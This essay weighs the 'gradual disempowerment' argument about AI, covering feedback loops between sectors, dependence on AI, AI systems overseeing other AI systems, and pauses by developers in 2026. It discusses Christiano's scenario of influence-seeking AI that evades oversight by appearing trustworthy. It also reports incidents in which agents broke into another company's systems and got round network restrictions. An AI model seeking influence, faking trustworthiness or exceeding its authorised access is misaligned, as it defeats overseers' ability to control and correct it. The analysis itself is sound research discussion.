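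Other evidence is mixed. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a reader asked why modern economies already support so many people who don't contribute to them. Another reply was that a country with gold near its ports has less reason to pay for schools than one that needs skilled workers. Governments do look after pensioners, which is encouraging, but pensioners have working relatives who care about them, and most workers expect to retire one day. If nobody's work mattered, nobody could rely on workers like these for support.

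### Dependence on the systems that need correcting

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano argued that delegating work to AI might become impossible to reverse. If companies had delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems as people, would oppose going back and would be powerful enough to prevent it.

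Kasneci and Kasneci describe a less dramatic process, calibration debt, in which a gap grows between how much people rely on a system and how much they have good reason to. This gap could widen in an office like the one that checked fewer and fewer insurance claims. Serious failures may be too rare to change how much the staff trust the system, so they learn how much their trust exceeds the evidence only when one causes significant harm.

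The argument requires that dependence on AI can permanently prevent a correction, and this premise has the least support. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill, and the one that followed doctors after they stopped using the software found no clear lasting decline. Users got OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, but the company retired it six months later. These cases show only that dependence can delay a correction.

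*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the theory assumes today's institutions respond to people well enough for their corrective loops to work, and that misjudging this would affect everything built on the assumption. In the Robodebt case, lawyers, tribunals and two watchdogs failed to stop a scheme based on simple division. If that is normal, institutions have less responsiveness to lose than the theory supposes, and AI would be making an old weakness worse.

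### Two sectors that correct themselves alone

The argument that many failures could add up to one catastrophe depends mostly on the last premise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power affects political decisions and culture, and that cultural changes affect markets and politics.

Two sectors that would each correct themselves if left alone can still drift further from what people want when each adds to the other's drift. A small calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how. Suppose the economy and politics have each drifted the same distance, and each corrects 30% of its own drift every year. Each also adds 40% of its drift to the other, as when companies spend their profits on lobbying and the new laws raise their profits. The total drift each year is then 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times the previous year's, so it grows about 2.6-fold in ten years. If each added only 20%, the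 total would shrink by a tenth each year, to about a third of its original size after ten years.

Nobody has measured these percentages for real societies. The failures in policing, lending, medicine and advertising happened largely separately, and there is little sign that one kept another going. Some were linked to politics. Meta's decisions, for example, depended partly on which governments threatened it with fines, but in Taiwan that link helped correct the failure.

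Trivedi and colleagues imagine how separate systems could combine to cause harm. Three AI booking services in San Francisco make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices because demand looks high. Hundreds of people can't get dinner even though there are empty tables, and every system has done what its owner asked. They also cite a real case of automated systems failing together, the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden plunge in American share prices. Prices recovered most of the loss within an hour.

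Christiano describes a version from which people could not recover. Training tries out enormous numbers of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would score well, because doing its job would be a good way to gain influence. Such systems might be useful for years. Then a war or a serious cyberattack could cause some of them to fail, and their failures would disrupt others. By then, people would depend on the systems too much to manage without them. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, and that any precise vision of the catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

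### Markets, owners and revolts

Critics say this account leaves out most of what keeps a society stable. Customers leave bad companies, courts strike down unlawful schemes, voters remove governments, and rivals publicise each other's faults. These are all balancing loops, and several appear in the earlier cases. In the two-sector calculation, the total drift would shrink if stronger courts and elections raised the yearly correction from 30% to 45%.

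*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the fullest published version of this criticism, from a sociological perspective. It points out that the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes the danger grow. In both, the public moves towards disaster without serious resistance. Jedlička thinks this is implausible, because disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who smashed machines in 1811–1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Skilled professionals who lose work to AI may also be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

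He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of market regulation and social security, while the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment directly. Global and permanent disempowerment would require all these systems to fail in a similar way.

Jedlička is right that any forecast should account for resistance, but his examples don't show that resistance succeeds. He acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect. Some of the processes he describes would also make a bad outcome more stable. For example, he imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" (workers and companies whose income depends on AI) defending AI's expansion against people the technology has harmed. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolt but assume that AI-assisted security forces would hold it off.

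Kulveit answered a broader form of the objection in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He calls it a shell game, after the trick in which a pea always seems to be under another cup. An economist says the state will regulate the economy, and someone who studies the state says culture will restrain the state. Each answer is reasonable alone, but if the economy, the state and culture all depend less on people than before, each is a weaker safeguard just when it is needed more to correct the others.

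This reply is a good answer to anyone who assumes that some other institution will cope, but it doesn't show that all institutions will weaken together. Courts and elections rely on officials obeying rulings and results, not on human labour in the way a factory does. It is an open question how much AI would change that obedience.

Ownership is a harder problem for the theory. Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need AI systems that don't do what their users want or end with power in the hands of a few people. If AI systems do what their users want and people own them, people could live on the profits. They could also have AI advisers invest for them, so they wouldn't be at a disadvantage against other investors.

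Defenders reply that the income would then depend on the state's willingness to protect property and pay benefits. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but in a fully automated economy she would have no wage to fall back on. They also doubt that formal ownership guarantees control. For example, British tax officials collect revenue in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it.

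English kings, however, knew they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed, and Parliament's supporters drove out James II. If people lost power to AI in a similar way, open conflict would probably break out well before they had lost all of it, as Jedlička expects. But if they voluntarily gave up decisions one at a time because the AI's advice was usually better, they might never have an obvious moment to object.

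### AI systems that check other AI systems

Capable AI might also make failures easier to correct. It could read every complaint about a bank, compare decisions across millions of cases, or explain a 2,000-page bill to a voter. Some of the loops in this reference persisted because nobody had the staff to look for them, and automated analysis would help with that. For instance, a program could easily have found Robodebt's averaging error by comparing a few thousand debts with people's payslips.

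Christiano compares oversight to an immune system and argues that it works only while the overseer understands more than the system it oversees. Once AI systems understand more than people do, the overseers must also be AI systems, and training could give them the same faults. Selecting systems that seem trustworthy would then favor those best at appearing trustworthy, whether or not they are.

When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot with user feedback, filtering by a second model often reduced the harm but did not end it, which gives some support to each side. The filter was a small, cheap model, and a better one might have done more. An overseer also doesn't always need to be cleverer than the system it oversees. For example, checking that a debt matches a payslip is much easier than running a welfare department.

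Even perfect oversight doesn't determine whose instructions the AI follows. A system that helps Meta meet its revenue target is working as intended, and an automated auditor that reports only to Meta's managers would only report what they already know.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

Another complaint is that the theory is too vague to test. One reader of Kulveit's post asked for detailed example trajectories, such as what a particular state might look like in five years, instead of abstract arguments with small local examples. Christiano's account is hard to refute because he says there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Prosperity would not count against it, since he expects people to get richer for a while.

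Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence that researchers could track, such as AI's share of GDP. They also quote a forecast by the researcher Andrew Critch that includes a date. Both are useful, but an optimist would also expect AI's share of GDP to rise, and no one can tell from a date alone what to look for beforehand.

Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at each step. Delegating decisions to AI is not disempowerment if people can still overrule it, replace it or change the institutions around it. A critic can doubt the conclusion without rejecting any premise outright. If each of the four premises has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 24%. At 90% each, it is 66%. Modest disagreements about the evidence can therefore lead to very different estimates of the danger, although other routes to the same outcome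 would raise the total.

A more testable version could predict, for example, that over the next five years, organisations that automate more of a task will take longer to correct faults in it than similar organisations that automate less. If they were just as quick, the third premise would lose much of its support. Comparing countries would test another part of the theory. If the technology drives the outcome, people's influence should decline in the EU, the United States and China alike as they automate, whereas the trends should differ if institutions matter as much as Jedlička thinks. His own account would also need to be more specific, because few outcomes could contradict the claim that futures may "branch, reverse, or undergo discontinuous shifts".

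### Pauses and promises in 2026

Christiano predicted that states that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. AI developers similarly risk falling behind their rivals if they slow down, and their behaviour in 2026 gave some early evidence of how they respond to that risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the theory well. The promise was a balancing loop that Anthropic had built for itself, and the company weakened it because of competition.

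The same summer, OpenAI's agents acted outside their limits during a security test and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

In September, an agent got round its network restrictions during another training run. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, covering most training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model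 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic also slowed some of its work, announcing in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes self-correction impossible. The companies lost time in a close race, and no court had ordered them to pause. Anthropic paused six months after weakening its promise, so a company may still pause when it no longer says it must. But the summer pauses lasted only weeks, and Anthropic's covered only selected work, not all development. Two leading rivals were also slowing down at about the same time, which reduced the competitive disadvantage for each. The September incident at OpenAI shows that its first round of repairs was not enough, though it doesn't show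 that the same fault survived.

The incidents are also easier to correct than the failures behind gradual disempowerment, which would come from systems whose customers are mostly pleased with them. When an agent intrudes on another company's systems, that company will complain, and the agent's developer has legal and commercial reasons to stop it. There is no evidence that these failures helped to sustain themselves, so they look more like repeated errors than errors stabilised by feedback.

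Christiano also warned that if developers are good at stopping small failures early, there may be no medium-sized ones to persuade people that a larger danger exists. That could be true, but it makes such events harder to interpret, because his theory would then fit both a developer that corrects its mistakes and one that doesn't. A much better test would be a fault that users liked, that every rival shared, and that a company could remove only by giving up a year's lead. GPT-4o's flattery met the first condition and partly met the second, since Claude flattered people too, but OpenAI didn't have to give up a year's lead to correct it.
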